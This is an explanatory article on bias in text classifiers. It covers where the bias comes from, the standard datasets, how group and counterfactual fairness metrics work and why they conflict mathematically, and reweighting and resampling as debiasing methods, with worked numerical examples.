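# Matching debiasing methods to kinds of bias in text classifiers, and how far to trust the fairness metrics

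## What kinds of bias do text classifiers have?

A text classifier is a program that sorts text into predefined categories. Publishers and online platforms use classifiers to find abusive comments, and recruiting software can use them to infer someone's occupation from an online biography. Researchers call a classifier biased when its predictions or errors differ systematically between social groups, for example when it recognises male surgeons more reliably than female ones.

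Most classifiers learn from labelled examples. People called annotators read many texts and label each one, for example as toxic or not toxic. Training then adjusts the classifier's numerical weights until its output matches the annotators' labels on as many examples as possible, and developers test it on labelled texts kept out of training. Since the late 2010s, developers have usually started with a pretrained language model such as BERT, a neural network that has already learned patterns of word use from a very large body of text, and continued its training on the labelled examples. Large language models can also classify from a written instruction, without labelled examples.

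The output is usually a score between 0 and 1, and whoever runs the classifier chooses a threshold above which a text counts as toxic. Vasserman's *Conversation—AI*, a set of slides from Jigsaw (a unit of Google's parent company, Alphabet), lists the scores that a naively trained toxicity classifier gave to some harmless sentences. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier wrongly flags this sentence as toxic, an error called a false positive. A plain definition of a Muslim as someone who practises Islam scored 0.46, so the classifier would flag it at a threshold of 0.4 but not at 0.5.

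The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of harmless texts that the classifier marks as toxic, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of toxic texts that it correctly marks. In practice, annotators decide which texts are toxic, so if they were unfair to a group, their mistakes affect both rates.

A toxicity classifier can flag harmless comments because they contain a word such as "gay". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017) traced such errors in a classifier they trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. The word "gay" occurred in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. About 9.6% of the comments in their test set were toxic. If the training set had the same rate, roughly 58% of the training comments containing "gay" were toxic. With few counterexamples, a classifier does well on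 such data by treating the word itself as evidence of toxicity. The imbalance varied considerably between words. The same calculation gives about 11% for "black", barely above the overall rate of 9.6%.

Dixon and colleagues also distinguish bias in a model from unfairness in its use. If a website deletes every comment above the threshold, people who want to discuss gay life lose out. If moderators instead review the highest-scoring comments first and publish nothing before review, comments with the word "gay" may appear sooner, so the same skewed scores would disadvantage everyone else.

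### Source, cue and protected attribute

When researchers write that a method works for one kind of bias, they may be referring to the bias source, the bias cue or the protected attribute. The source is the stage at which the bias arose, which can be labelling, data selection, pretraining or classifier training. The cue is the part of the text that triggers the skewed prediction. It may be an identity term (a word that names a social group, such as "Muslim" or "woman"), a dialect marker, or an indirect feature that correlates with a group. The protected attribute is the characteristic, such as gender, race or religion, that defines the groups whose treatment is compared.

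The film festival comment has a place on all three scales. Its protected attribute is sexual orientation and its cue is an identity term. Its source is, on the usual reading, the selection of the training data, since annotators may have labelled every comment correctly and the trouble would remain. Google's *Pinpointing the Bias* supports that reading for Perspective, the public toxicity classifier that Jigsaw offers to websites. The team had audited the human labels for accuracy before users found the false positives, and a second audit showed that most training comments with identity terms for race, religion and gender bore the toxic label. (Perspective itself is now history, or nearly so: Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets the end of the service at December 31, 2026.)

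Replacing "gay" with "Muslim" changes only the protected attribute, so a method that adds harmless sentences containing the neglected word ought to help in both cases. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found a different kind of bias in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*. Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 95% and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 6%. The first phrase is African American English (AAE), whose speakers understand it as harmless. The protected attribute is race, but the phrase doesn't name a race, so a method that swaps or deletes identity terms has nothing to change. A method can therefore reduce racial bias against comments that mention Black people without reducing it against comments that Black people write.

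### A framework for the sources

The sources have the most developed theory of these scales. In *Predictive Biases in Natural Language Processing Models*, Shah, Schwartz and Hovy (2019) complained that researchers treated the symptoms of bias without asking where it came from, and proposed a common framework. It starts from an ideal distribution, which is how outcomes ought to be spread over groups in a given application. An outcome disparity exists when the model's predictions, broken down by a human attribute, depart from that ideal. An error disparity exists when the model's errors are larger for people with one value of the attribute than for people with another, as with the film festival comment.

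Outcome disparity is the harder notion to apply because someone has to choose the ideal. For example, the ideal could be for a model to use male and female pronouns for computer scientists in their present proportions or in equal ones. Shah and colleagues leave that choice to the framework's user. They also define bias relative to an application, so a model may be biased for one population and unbiased for another.

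They then distinguish four sources from which such disparities arise.

**Label bias** is systematic error in the labels that differs between groups. *Five sources of bias in natural language processing* (Hovy and Prabhumoye, 2021) describes several causes. Annotators may be careless, they may disagree because more than one label is defensible, or they may not know the linguistic norms of the people whose writing they judge. Sap and colleagues tested the last of these by asking crowdworkers whether each of 1,351 tweets could offend anyone, with 0 for no, 0.5 for maybe and 1 for yes. For tweets in African American English (AAE), the mean rating was 0.55 when workers saw only the text and 0.44 when the instructions pointed out the dialect. The text was the same, so part of the original rating came from what annotators did not know. However, Sap and colleagues concede that people who know a study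 concerns race may soften their answers to avoid looking prejudiced.

**Selection bias** has a narrower and a wider meaning. Shah and colleagues use it for cases where the users who produced the training data differ from the users to whom the model will apply. Their standard example is software for analyzing grammar that was trained on *Wall Street Journal* articles and works best on the prose of middle-aged white men. This definition does not quite fit the film festival example, where the writers' identity is irrelevant. Work on classifiers commonly uses a wider sense, in which some combinations of group and label are over- or under-represented compared with the population. Elsafoury, Katsigiannis and Ramzan (2023), in *On Bias and Fairness in NLP*, for instance, measure it as the difference between two groups in the share of their examples labeled toxic. A difference does not by itself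 show selection bias, because a representative sample will also have one if online abuse mentions gay people more often than straight people.

**Overamplification** occurs when a model enlarges a small difference between groups in its training data. It can happen even when the labels and sample are sound. Shah and colleagues cite a collection of captioned images in which 58% of the captions about a person in a kitchen mentioned women; models trained on it predicted women in 63% of such cases. Hovy and Prabhumoye attribute overamplification partly to the training objective, which rewards correct predictions regardless of their basis. The film festival error probably also comes partly from overamplification, since Dixon and colleagues list the dataset's size and the training method among the error's causes, along with the imbalance in the comments.

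Elsafoury and colleagues use "overamplification bias" in a second sense that can mislead. They compute it from the training data alone, as the difference in the number of examples for each group, because they expect the model to amplify this difference. Findings about overamplification in this sense therefore describe only group sizes.

**Representation bias** consists of group stereotypes that a pretrained language model contains before training on the classification task. For example, the model may link "doctor" more closely to male pronouns than to female ones. Shah and colleagues call this semantic bias and treat it separately because the unbalanced population consists of words in contexts, not people. Separate treatment is also practical because those who build on a pretrained model often have no access to the text it was trained on. Elsafoury and colleagues call this source "upstream"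 and group the other three as "downstream".

Shah and colleagues end with a checklist that pairs each source of bias with a remedy. They advise retraining the annotators or statistically adjusting the data for label bias, and resampling or reweighting the data to match the target population for selection bias. They suggest artificially matched distributions or a penalty on disparity during training for overamplification, and retraining or adjusting the word representations for representation bias. The checklist is the most explicit form of the idea of matching method to bias, but it is based on a literature survey and reasoning from the definitions, without an experiment comparing the remedies.

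The survey lists some remedies for more than one source of bias. For example, it gives reweighting as a remedy for both selection bias and overamplification, and does the same for adding copies of texts with male and female words swapped. The sources also interact. A researcher who balances a dataset by age may change how often each label goes with each age group, and the model will use the new correlation. Early classifiers built to distinguish post-traumatic stress disorder from depression in social media posts mainly captured the writers' age and gender.

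Hovy and Prabhumoye keep the four sources and add a fifth, research design, meaning the choice of languages, topics and methods, which reflects who does the research. Most work on language technology is about English, partly because English data and tools already exist, and each new English study makes the next one easier. No debiasing method acts on this source. Hovy and Prabhumoye advise naming the language of a study, even when it is English, and asking whether the finding would hold in another language.

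### The datasets, and whose group they record

Debiasing experiments reuse a few datasets, all in English, which differ in whose group matters. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) introduced the Civil Comments data, which many papers call the Jigsaw dataset. *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019) collected biographies from the web, and *Large Scale Crowdsourcing and Characterization of Twitter Abusive Behavior* (Founta, Djouvas and colleagues, 2018) collected tweets.

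| Dataset | Texts | What the label records | Whose group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments (Jigsaw) | 1.8 million online comments | Toxic or not toxic | People mentioned in the comment |
| Bias in Bios | 397,340 online biographies | One of 28 occupations | The subject of the biography |
| Founta tweets | 80,000 tweets | Abusive, hateful, normal or spam | Not recorded; other researchers infer the author's dialect |

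In Civil Comments, toxic means rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone want to leave a conversation. For 450,000 of the comments, raters also answered questions such as which genders or religions the comment referenced. Because raters identified these references, a remark on same-sex marriage counts as mentioning gay people even though it contains no term from a fixed list. Overall, 8% of the comments are toxic, compared with 28.4% of those that mention gay people and 22.8% of those that mention heterosexual people. The rate is therefore high even for comments that mention the majority group when sexual orientation is the subject of an argument.

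Vasserman states that the groups are neither the writers nor the recipients of the comments. Elsafoury and colleagues nevertheless describe them as the targets of the toxicity, but a comment can mention a group without targeting it, for example by defending Muslims while insulting somebody else. A classifier with equal error rates across these groups treats mentions of them alike, but the data cannot show how it treats their members as writers.

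Bias in Bios uses a different task, predicting a person's occupation from a biography without its first sentence, which names the occupation. De-Arteaga and colleagues inferred each subject's gender from the pronouns, which limits the data to two genders. Many subjects probably wrote their own biographies in the third person, but nobody can be sure which. A simple classifier based only on which words were present correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those correctly identified, so recruiting with this classifier would have worsened the profession's gender imbalance. Since the classifier used no pretrained model, representation bias cannot explain the gap.

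The biographies are also the standard dataset for studying indirect cues. De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs", then trained another classifier to guess the subject's gender from the remaining text. It was right up to 68.2% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the words it relied on most included "women", "husband" and "mother". The deletions narrowed the gaps between men and women with almost no loss of accuracy, but large gaps remained in some occupations.

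The Founta tweets come from a random stream of Twitter posts. Abuse is rare in such a stream, so Founta and colleagues drew an eighth of the sample from tweets with strongly negative sentiment and at least one word from a list of offensive terms. A word list may pull in tweets that use a listed word without hostility, so the sampling could have strengthened the link between dialect and abuse. Five crowdworkers judged each tweet. Nearly half of the annotators came from Venezuela and about a tenth from the United States. Annotators from outside the United States may misread AAE, which would be label bias.

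Sap and colleagues supplied the missing group information with a statistical model that uses a tweet's vocabulary to estimate whether it is in AAE or "white-aligned" English. Dialect is an imperfect proxy for race, because many African Americans do not write in AAE and some other people do. They trained a classifier on a version of the Founta data and found that it wrongly marked 26.0% of the non-abusive AAE tweets as abusive, against 4.5% of the white-aligned ones. Overall accuracy was nearly the same for AAE and white-aligned tweets (81.4% and 82.7%), because the classifier more often missed harmful or spam tweets in white-aligned English. It labeled as normal 30.5% of the white-aligned tweets that annotators had marked abusive, hateful or spam, against 4.2% of the AAE tweets marked that way.

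## What do the fairness metrics measure, and can they all be satisfied?

Sap and colleagues' classifier has similar accuracy on the two dialects but different false positive rates, so whether it looks fair depends on which measure we compare. Researchers have proposed dozens of such comparisons, called fairness metrics, based on different ideas of equal treatment.

Extrinsic metrics evaluate the finished classifier's predictions, while intrinsic metrics measure associations inside a language model. Most extrinsic metrics for text are either group metrics, which compare rates between groups on real texts, or counterfactual metrics, which measure how the prediction changes when the group named in a text changes.

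### Comparing rates between groups

Suppose we run a toxicity classifier on 1,000 comments that mention group A and 1,000 that mention group B. In both groups it catches 80% of the toxic comments (TPR 0.8) and wrongly flags 10% of the harmless ones (FPR 0.1), but group A has twice as many toxic comments.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 200 | 100 |
| Harmless comments | 800 | 900 |
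| Toxic and flagged | 160 | 80 |
| Harmless but flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Share of all comments flagged | 24% | 17% |
| Share of flagged comments that are toxic (precision) | 67% | 47% |

The common group metrics are differences between shares like P(flagged | toxic, A), the share of toxic comments about A that the classifier flags.

- Demographic parity gap = |P(flagged | A) − P(flagged | B)| = |0.24 − 0.17| = 0.07
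- TPR gap = |P(flagged | toxic, A) − P(flagged | toxic, B)| = |0.8 − 0.8| = 0
- FPR gap = |P(flagged | harmless, A) − P(flagged | harmless, B)| = |0.1 − 0.1| = 0
- Precision gap = |P(toxic | flagged, A) − P(toxic | flagged, B)| = |0.67 − 0.47| = 0.20

A classifier satisfies equal opportunity when the TPR gap is zero, and equalized odds when the TPR and FPR gaps are both zero. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) introduced both terms in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Such gaps are still the usual measure of fairness. Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) write in *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* that many methods in language research measure fairness by differences in performance between groups.

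Demographic parity requires a decision to fall on both groups equally often. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, considers it well suited to hiring and admissions, where an institution may want, or be legally required, to select equal proportions of each group. Hardt and colleagues object that an employer could satisfy it by choosing qualified applicants from one group and unqualified ones from the other. A perfect classifier also violates it whenever the true rates differ between groups. In the example, a perfect classifier would flag 20% of the comments about A and 10% of those about B, a larger gap than the imperfect classifier's.

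One advantage of demographic parity for text is that it is calculated without labels. If annotators have marked harmless AAE tweets as abusive, a classifier that copies their mistakes exactly will have an error rate of zero in both dialects when scored against those labels, but it will still flag AAE tweets more often. That difference in flag rates is only a reason to suspect the labels, since correct labels could produce it too.

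Under equal opportunity, people who merit a good outcome should have the same chance of getting it. In the standard example, equal shares of each group's applicants who would repay a loan should receive one. This fits the Bias in Bios data, where a recruiter's software may help the surgeons it classifies correctly. In toxicity detection, the positive label is bad for the writer, so the FPR gap matters more for people who write harmless comments. The TPR gap also matters there, because a low TPR on comments that mention a group leaves more of the abuse about that group online. Equalized odds covers both kinds of error, and a model that performs well only on the majority fails it.

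Equal precision requires that flagged comments be equally likely to be toxic whichever group they mention. In the example, two-thirds of the flagged comments about A are toxic, but less than half of those about B are. The related condition for scores is calibration within groups, which requires, for example, that 70% of comments with a score of 0.7 be toxic in each group. In *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) defend calibration by arguing that, without it, decision-makers would have an incentive to treat people with the same score differently according to their group.

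None of these ideas is obviously the right one. *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML through Economic Models* (2018) presents demographic parity, equalized odds and equal predictive values as special cases of one economic account of equality of opportunity. This suggests that people who disagree over metrics partly disagree over what equal opportunity requires.

### Comparing scores without a threshold

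All the gaps above depend on the chosen threshold, so Borkan and colleagues built metrics from the scores themselves. They start from the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means that the classifier orders every such pair correctly, and 0.5 is what chance would give. For each group they compute three versions, where "background" means comments that do not mention the group:

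- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group. A low value means that the classifier cannot tell them apart.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic background comments with harmless comments that mention the group. A low value points to false positives for the group.
- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless background comments with toxic comments that mention the group. A low value points to false negatives.

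An AUC gap is the difference in one of these values between two groups.

Perspective's first toxicity model shows why one value is not enough. Borkan and colleagues ran it on about 77,000 sentences generated from templates with 50 identity terms. For "homosexual", the subgroup AUC was 0.98, so the model separated toxic from harmless sentences very well when they all contained the word. But the BPSN AUC was 0.43, which means that a harmless sentence with the word got a higher toxicity score than a toxic sentence without it more than half the time, so no single threshold could have worked for sentences with and without the word.

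Two other metrics, the average equality gaps, detect shifts that are too small to cause such mistakes. The version for harmless comments equals ½ − P(a harmless background comment outscores a harmless comment about the group). It runs from −0.5 to 0.5, and 0 means no shift. For sentences with "gay", the BPSN AUC rose from 0.57 in the first Perspective model to 0.84 in the sixth, but the average equality gap only fell from 0.48 to 0.47. Harmless sentences with the word still outscored harmless sentences without it about 97% of the time. This shift matters if moderators use the scores to order their queue, but it matters less if a threshold still separates the toxic comments from the harmless ones.

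The average equality gap measures how often one group scores higher, not by how much. If every harmless comment about a group scored 0.11 and every other harmless comment scored 0.10, the gap would be 0.5, the largest possible. Borkan and colleagues also point out that all five metrics fail to detect when a group's scores spread more widely around the same averages, if the scores of toxic and harmless comments don't overlap.

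### Changing the group in the text

Group metrics use only counts of groups, labels and predictions. Hardt and colleagues call such measures "oblivious" and prove that they cannot distinguish some situations that people might judge differently, because the counts can be identical even when group, label and prediction depend on each other in different ways. Counterfactual metrics test the dependence directly by editing the text.

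Garg, Perot and colleagues (2018), in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness*, describe a toxicity model that gave "Some people are gay" a score of 0.98 and "Some people are straight" a score of 0.02. If f(x) is the score of a comment x, and x′ is the same comment with the group swapped, then

counterfactual gap = |f(x) − f(x′)| = |0.98 − 0.02| = 0.96.

The metric rests on the moral idea that the same remark should receive the same treatment whichever group it names. With a longer list of identity terms, the metric averages the difference in the classifier's output over all possible swaps in a comment, and then over all comments. The baseline model had an average gap of 0.140 on real non-toxic comments.

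That idea depends on the two remarks being equivalent. "That's so gay" is a common insult and "That's so straight" is not, so a good classifier should score them differently. Garg and colleagues call such pairs asymmetric counterfactuals. They concentrated on harmless comments, where they expected few such pairs, and used only comments of at most ten tokens (roughly, words), because swaps in longer texts more often produce nonsense. The average gap of 0.140 was therefore measured on short, harmless comments.

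A classifier can pass a group metric and fail a counterfactual one, or the reverse. Suppose that in a test set, every comment that mentions Muslims is about food and every comment that mentions Christians is about music. A classifier that labels all of these comments correctly satisfies equalized odds. It may still mislabel a comment about Muslims and music, which the test set lacks but which swapping the group names creates. Conversely, a classifier could give identical scores to every swapped pair but classify only the comments about music accurately. Its counterfactual gap would be zero, but its error rates would differ between the groups. Later experiments found such disagreements between the two kinds of metric.

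Two limits follow from the formula. The metric cannot register dialect bias, since the swap changes only identity terms. And because the formula has no labels in it, a classifier that gives every comment the same score has a perfect counterfactual gap. (A classifier that flags nothing also satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds, so every one of these metrics needs an accuracy figure beside it.)

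### Why the group metrics conflict

In the worked example, equalized odds holds while demographic parity and equal precision fail. A different threshold would not make all three hold, because they conflict whenever the groups have different base rates. The base rate, p, is the share of a group's comments that are toxic, which is 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B.

Demographic parity requires a classifier to flag the same share of comments in each group. That share is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR, where p is the group's base rate of toxic comments. If both groups have a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.1, but their base rates are 0.2 and 0.1, their flag rates differ by (0.2 − 0.1) × (0.8 − 0.1) = 0.07. With equal TPRs and FPRs across groups, the difference is zero only if the base rates are equal or if TPR equals FPR, and in the latter case a flag carries no information about toxicity.

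For precision, Chouldechova gives an equation that holds in any group:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × TPR

This follows from the ratio of wrong flags to right flags, which equals (1 − precision)/precision and also depends on how many harmless and toxic comments there were to flag. If precision and TPR are the same in both groups but p is not, the FPRs must differ. To raise B's precision to A's 0.67 while keeping its TPR at 0.8, the classifier would have to cut B's FPR to 0.044. It would then wrongly flag harmless comments about A more than twice as often as those about B. If B's FPR stays at 0.1, its precision cannot reach 0.67. Even if the classifier caught all 100 toxic comments about B, it would also flag 90 harmless ones, for a precision of 0.53.

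One exception to the equation's constraint is a classifier that never flags a harmless comment. Its precision is 1 and its FPR is 0 in every group, whatever the base rates, and it can miss the same share of toxic comments in each group, but few toxicity classifiers come close to this.

The equation arose from a dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high risk. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was equally reliable for both groups. Both claims were accurate. The reoffending rate was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white ones, so any cutoff with equal precision for both groups would leave some imbalance in their error rates.

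Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. They consider three conditions: calibration within groups, an equal average score for the positive cases of both groups, and an equal average score for the negative cases. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

The base rates in the worked example show why. Calibration makes each group's average score equal its base rate, so the averages must be 0.2 for A and 0.1 for B, a difference of 0.1. Suppose toxic comments have the same average score, m₁, in both groups, and harmless comments have the same average score, m₀. The average is then 0.2m₁ + 0.8m₀ for A and 0.1m₁ + 0.9m₀ for B, a difference of 0.1 × (m₁ − m₀). The two differences are equal only if m₁ − m₀ = 1. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so every toxic comment must score 1 and every harmless one 0.

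Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, generalize this argument and extend it to every pair of criteria among demographic parity, equalized odds and calibration. When base rates differ, an informative but imperfect score cannot satisfy any two of them exactly and at all score levels.

Real text data seldom meets the condition of equal base rates. In Civil Comments, 13.7% of comments that mention women are labelled toxic, compared with 15.0% of those that mention men and 21.3% of those that mention transgender people. Label bias may account for part of these differences, but the mathematics still applies because it concerns whatever labels the metric uses.

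### Can the metrics hold approximately?

The main reply to these results is that exact equality is unnecessary. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) point out that practitioners often accept a difference of a few percentage points between groups, and they calculate how much room this tolerance leaves for satisfying the metrics together.

A better classifier can keep the gaps in TPR, FPR and precision small at the same time. Suppose one lowers B's FPR in the worked example from 0.10 to 0.05 and changes nothing else. It now flags 80 toxic and 45 harmless comments about B, so B's precision is 0.64 against A's 0.67. The TPR gap is 0, the FPR gap is 0.05 and the precision gap is about 0.03. However, the demographic parity gap grows from 0.07 to 0.115.

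Bell and colleagues counted the combinations of FPR, false negative rate (1 − TPR) and precision that satisfy all three conditions on a fine grid of values, for all pairs of base rates. The number rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of ten points. At five points, they found many solutions as long as the base rates differed by less than 20 points. There were more solutions when both rates were near 50%, so base rates of 0.4 and 0.5 allowed more than 0.1 and 0.2. Toxicity detection therefore tends to have fewer solutions, because most of its base rates are low. Groups defined by two attributes at once, such as Black women, reduce the number further because their base rates usually differ more.

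The result also depends on which conditions are chosen. If accuracy replaces precision, Bell and colleagues calculate that the share of all possible error rates that meet the conditions is 4t/d − 4t²/d², where t is the tolerance and d is the difference between the base rates. For t = 0.05 and d = 0.1, this equals 1, so every combination of error rates meets the conditions. Near-equal accuracy therefore requires very little in a case like the worked example, where near-equal precision requires a real improvement for B.

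They then looked for solutions in five real datasets, none of them text, on subjects such as school exams, loans and diabetes. Most of the 16 prediction tasks had a solution for at least some ways of grouping people. There was none for a Ukrainian language exam with base rates of 4.3% for girls and 10.7% for boys. Each solution is a set of people whose selection would satisfy the conditions, and the researchers could use the true outcomes to choose that set. The results therefore show that a solution can exist, but not that a classifier could find it from the available information.

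This work also does not contradict Kleinberg and colleagues, who proved that for approximate fairness, as the tolerance shrinks towards zero, the data must come closer to equal base rates or perfect prediction. Five points may be a generous tolerance. In the modified example, an FPR gap of 0.05 means that harmless comments about A are flagged twice as often as harmless comments about B, and the people affected might not call that approximately equal.

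Another way out is to require the score to be calibrated within groups and the yes-or-no decisions made from it to have equal error rates. Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar showed that this is sometimes possible, a result reviewed in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026). A platform could then show moderators a calibrated score and use separate rules for automatic removal. By Chouldechova's equation, the removals would still differ in precision between groups.

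Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, worked out how the gaps constrain one another when none of them is zero. They assume a score that is calibrated over the whole population. For such a score, a weighted sum of the calibration gaps and the error gaps equals a fixed amount, which they call the total unfairness budget:

budget = mean squared error × (A's share of the toxic comments − A's share of the harmless comments)

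To apply this to yes-or-no flags, they treat each flag as a score equal to the overall share of comments with that flag that are toxic. In the original worked example, the budget is 0.0786 × (0.667 − 0.471) = 0.0154. Because the error rates are equal, about 63% of the budget goes to the precision gap and the rest to the gap in toxicity rates among unflagged comments, which are 5.3% for A and 2.4% for B. With B's FPR at 0.05, the classifier is more accurate and the budget shrinks to 0.0137.

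A debiasing method that leaves the mean squared error unchanged can only move unfairness from one kind of gap to another, and a method that increases the error also increases the total unfairness. In experiments on COMPAS data, Elzayn and Goldin found that methods from two public toolkits tended to lower one gap while raising both another gap and the total. Because gaps in opposite directions cancel in the total, a small total does not guarantee that each gap is small.

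Matsui Smola and Smola also prove that no finite list of criteria can certify fairness. If the two groups' data differ at all, some criterion outside the list fails, even when base rates are equal. However, they define a criterion broadly enough to include the average of almost any function of the text, so it would count as a violation if comments about Muslims contained the word "mosque" more often. The theorem is a good reason to distrust any claim that a classifier is certified as fair, but many of the violations it guarantees would not concern anyone.

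### From many gaps to one score

With two groups and one kind of decision, there is one TPR gap. Bias in Bios has 28 occupations, so it has 28 gaps between men and women, and a toxicity test may cover 50 identity terms. To compare classifiers, researchers usually reduce the gaps to one number. *Fair Enough* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2023) divides this into two steps, first combining the groups within each class, such as an occupation, and then combining the classes.

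The formulas differ in how much weight they give the largest gaps. Some papers report only the maximum gap. Dixon and colleagues' false positive equality difference adds up the absolute differences between each group's FPR and the overall FPR. *What's in a Name?* (2019), a study of Bias in Bios, uses the root mean square (RMS), which is the square root of the average squared gap across occupations. The researchers chose RMS because squaring gives large gaps more influence, and they cared most about reducing large biases.

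These choices can change which classifier looks fairer. The table shows invented TPR gaps between women and men in four occupations.

| | Surgeon | Nurse | Teacher | Attorney | Maximum | Sum | RMS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.053 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.050 |

Classifier 1 is fairer by the sum, but Classifier 2 is slightly fairer by the RMS and clearly fairer by the maximum. Which is preferable depends on whether a large disadvantage for female surgeons is worse than a moderate one in every occupation. Whoever chooses the formula answers that question without anyone having discussed it.

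Han and colleagues show that most of these formulas are cases of the generalized mean, (average of gapᵖ)^(1/p), where p is a chosen exponent, not a base rate. It is the ordinary average when p = 1 and the RMS when p = 2, and it approaches the maximum as p grows. They recommend that papers report the exponent and the reason for choosing it. They also distinguish between combining gaps, ratios and the groups' raw scores. The minimum raw score reflects the philosopher John Rawls's idea of judging an arrangement by how the worst-off fare. Unlike a gap, it cannot improve merely because the better-served group does worse.

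*Quantifying Social Biases in NLP* (Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah, 2021) identified a further defect in the false positive equality difference and its counterpart for false negatives. Both are sums that are not divided by the number of groups, so a test with 50 identity terms will tend to give a much higher figure than a test with 10, even if the classifier treats the average term equally well in both. Many papers have relied on these two metrics alone, and their figures are not comparable unless the tests cover the same number of groups.

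Ratios have the opposite weakness to differences. FPRs of 0.02 and 0.01 differ by only one percentage point, but their ratio is 2, the same as for 0.6 and 0.3. Czarnowska and colleagues therefore consider ratios misleading unless a paper also reports the original rates.

### Families of metrics

The same study is the most systematic attempt to put the metrics in order. Starting from 146 papers on social bias in language technology, Czarnowska and colleagues found 26 extrinsic metrics that compare groups, and fitted 22 of them into three families:

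- Pairwise comparison: compare every group with every other and average the results. The TPR gap between men and women is the simplest case.
- Background comparison: compare each group with a reference, such as all the test data or a privileged group. The false positive equality difference belongs here.
- Multi-group comparison: compute one figure from all the groups at once, for example the standard deviation of their scores.

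Within a family, a metric is defined by what it measures for each group (such as FPR or the set of scores) and how it compares the results. Each family has a group version for real texts and a counterfactual version for edited ones. Much of the apparent variety among metrics comes from a few choices that authors made differently, often without comment.

Czarnowska and colleagues applied the metrics to sentiment classifiers to see how much the choices matter. The classifiers, which label text as positive or negative, were built on RoBERTa, a pretrained model similar to BERT, and tested on template sentences such as "I liked that ___ writer". The results depended most on what was measured for each group. For sentences with the identity term "cis", the false negative metric showed a prominent bias but the false positive metric showed none, because the classifier had trouble only with positive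 sentences. Averaging over many groups also made a problem that affected only one or two look smaller. The test sentences were simple and artificial, so these results show how the metrics can diverge, but not how often they do on real text.

Of the 16 group metrics in Czarnowska and colleagues' scheme, 13 use the classifier's final decisions, while all six counterfactual metrics use its probabilities. If a debiasing method improves a counterfactual metric but leaves a group metric unchanged, the scores may have moved without crossing the decision threshold. The researchers advise reporting at least one metric based on decisions and one based on probabilities, along with the result for each group.

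## How do the debiasing methods work?

A debiasing method is meant to stop a classifier from relying on a statistical dependence between a group and something else, such as a label. Two things are dependent when knowing one changes the probability of the other. In the worked example with groups A and B, 15% of all comments are toxic but 20% of those about A are, so the label depends on the group. A classifier trained on these comments may give harmless comments higher toxicity scores just because they are about A.

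The methods differ in which dependence they break and what information they need beforehand. Some need a group label for every training text, some need a list of identity terms or a program that detects dialect, and a few need no prior information. *Addressing Both Statistical and Causal Gender Fairness in NLP Models* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2024) sorts them by whether they act on the training data, during training, or on the finished classifier's output. With a prompted language model, a developer can also change the prompt.

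### Reweighting and resampling

Suppose the 2,000 comments in the worked example are now training data. Training normally reduces the classifier's total error, to which every comment contributes equally. Reweighting multiplies each comment's error by

w(g, y) = P(g) × P(y) / P(g, y)

where g is the group, y is the label and P(g, y) is the share of training comments that have both. The numerator is what that share would be if group and label were independent.

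| | Comments | Share if independent | Actual share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic, A | 200 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 150 |
| Toxic, B | 100 | 0.075 | 0.05 | 1.5 | 150 |
| Harmless, A | 800 | 0.425 | 0.40 | 1.06 | 850 |
| Harmless, B | 900 | 0.425 | 0.45 | 0.94 | 850 |

In the weighted data, 15% of the comments about each group are toxic, so the group alone no longer helps to predict the label.

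The weights also shift the scores. If a type of comment is toxic half the time in the original data, whichever group it mentions, a classifier that fitted the weighted data perfectly would score it 0.41 when it mentions A and 0.61 when it mentions B. This shift is correct if selection bias produced the difference between 20% and 10%, for example because the people who collected the data searched for abuse about A. If abuse about A really is twice as common, the new scores are too low for A and too high for B, so the classifier is no longer calibrated within groups.

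Resampling has a similar effect but removes or duplicates comments instead of weighting them. Han, Baldwin and Cohn (2021), in *Balancing out Bias*, compare several targets for this balancing, which give quite different results in the example:

- Equal group sizes change nothing, since each group already has 1,000 comments.
- Equal group sizes within each label leave 100 toxic and 800 harmless comments per group.
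- Equal sizes for all four combinations leave 100 comments in each. The developer discards 1,600 of the 2,000 comments and trains on data that are half toxic.

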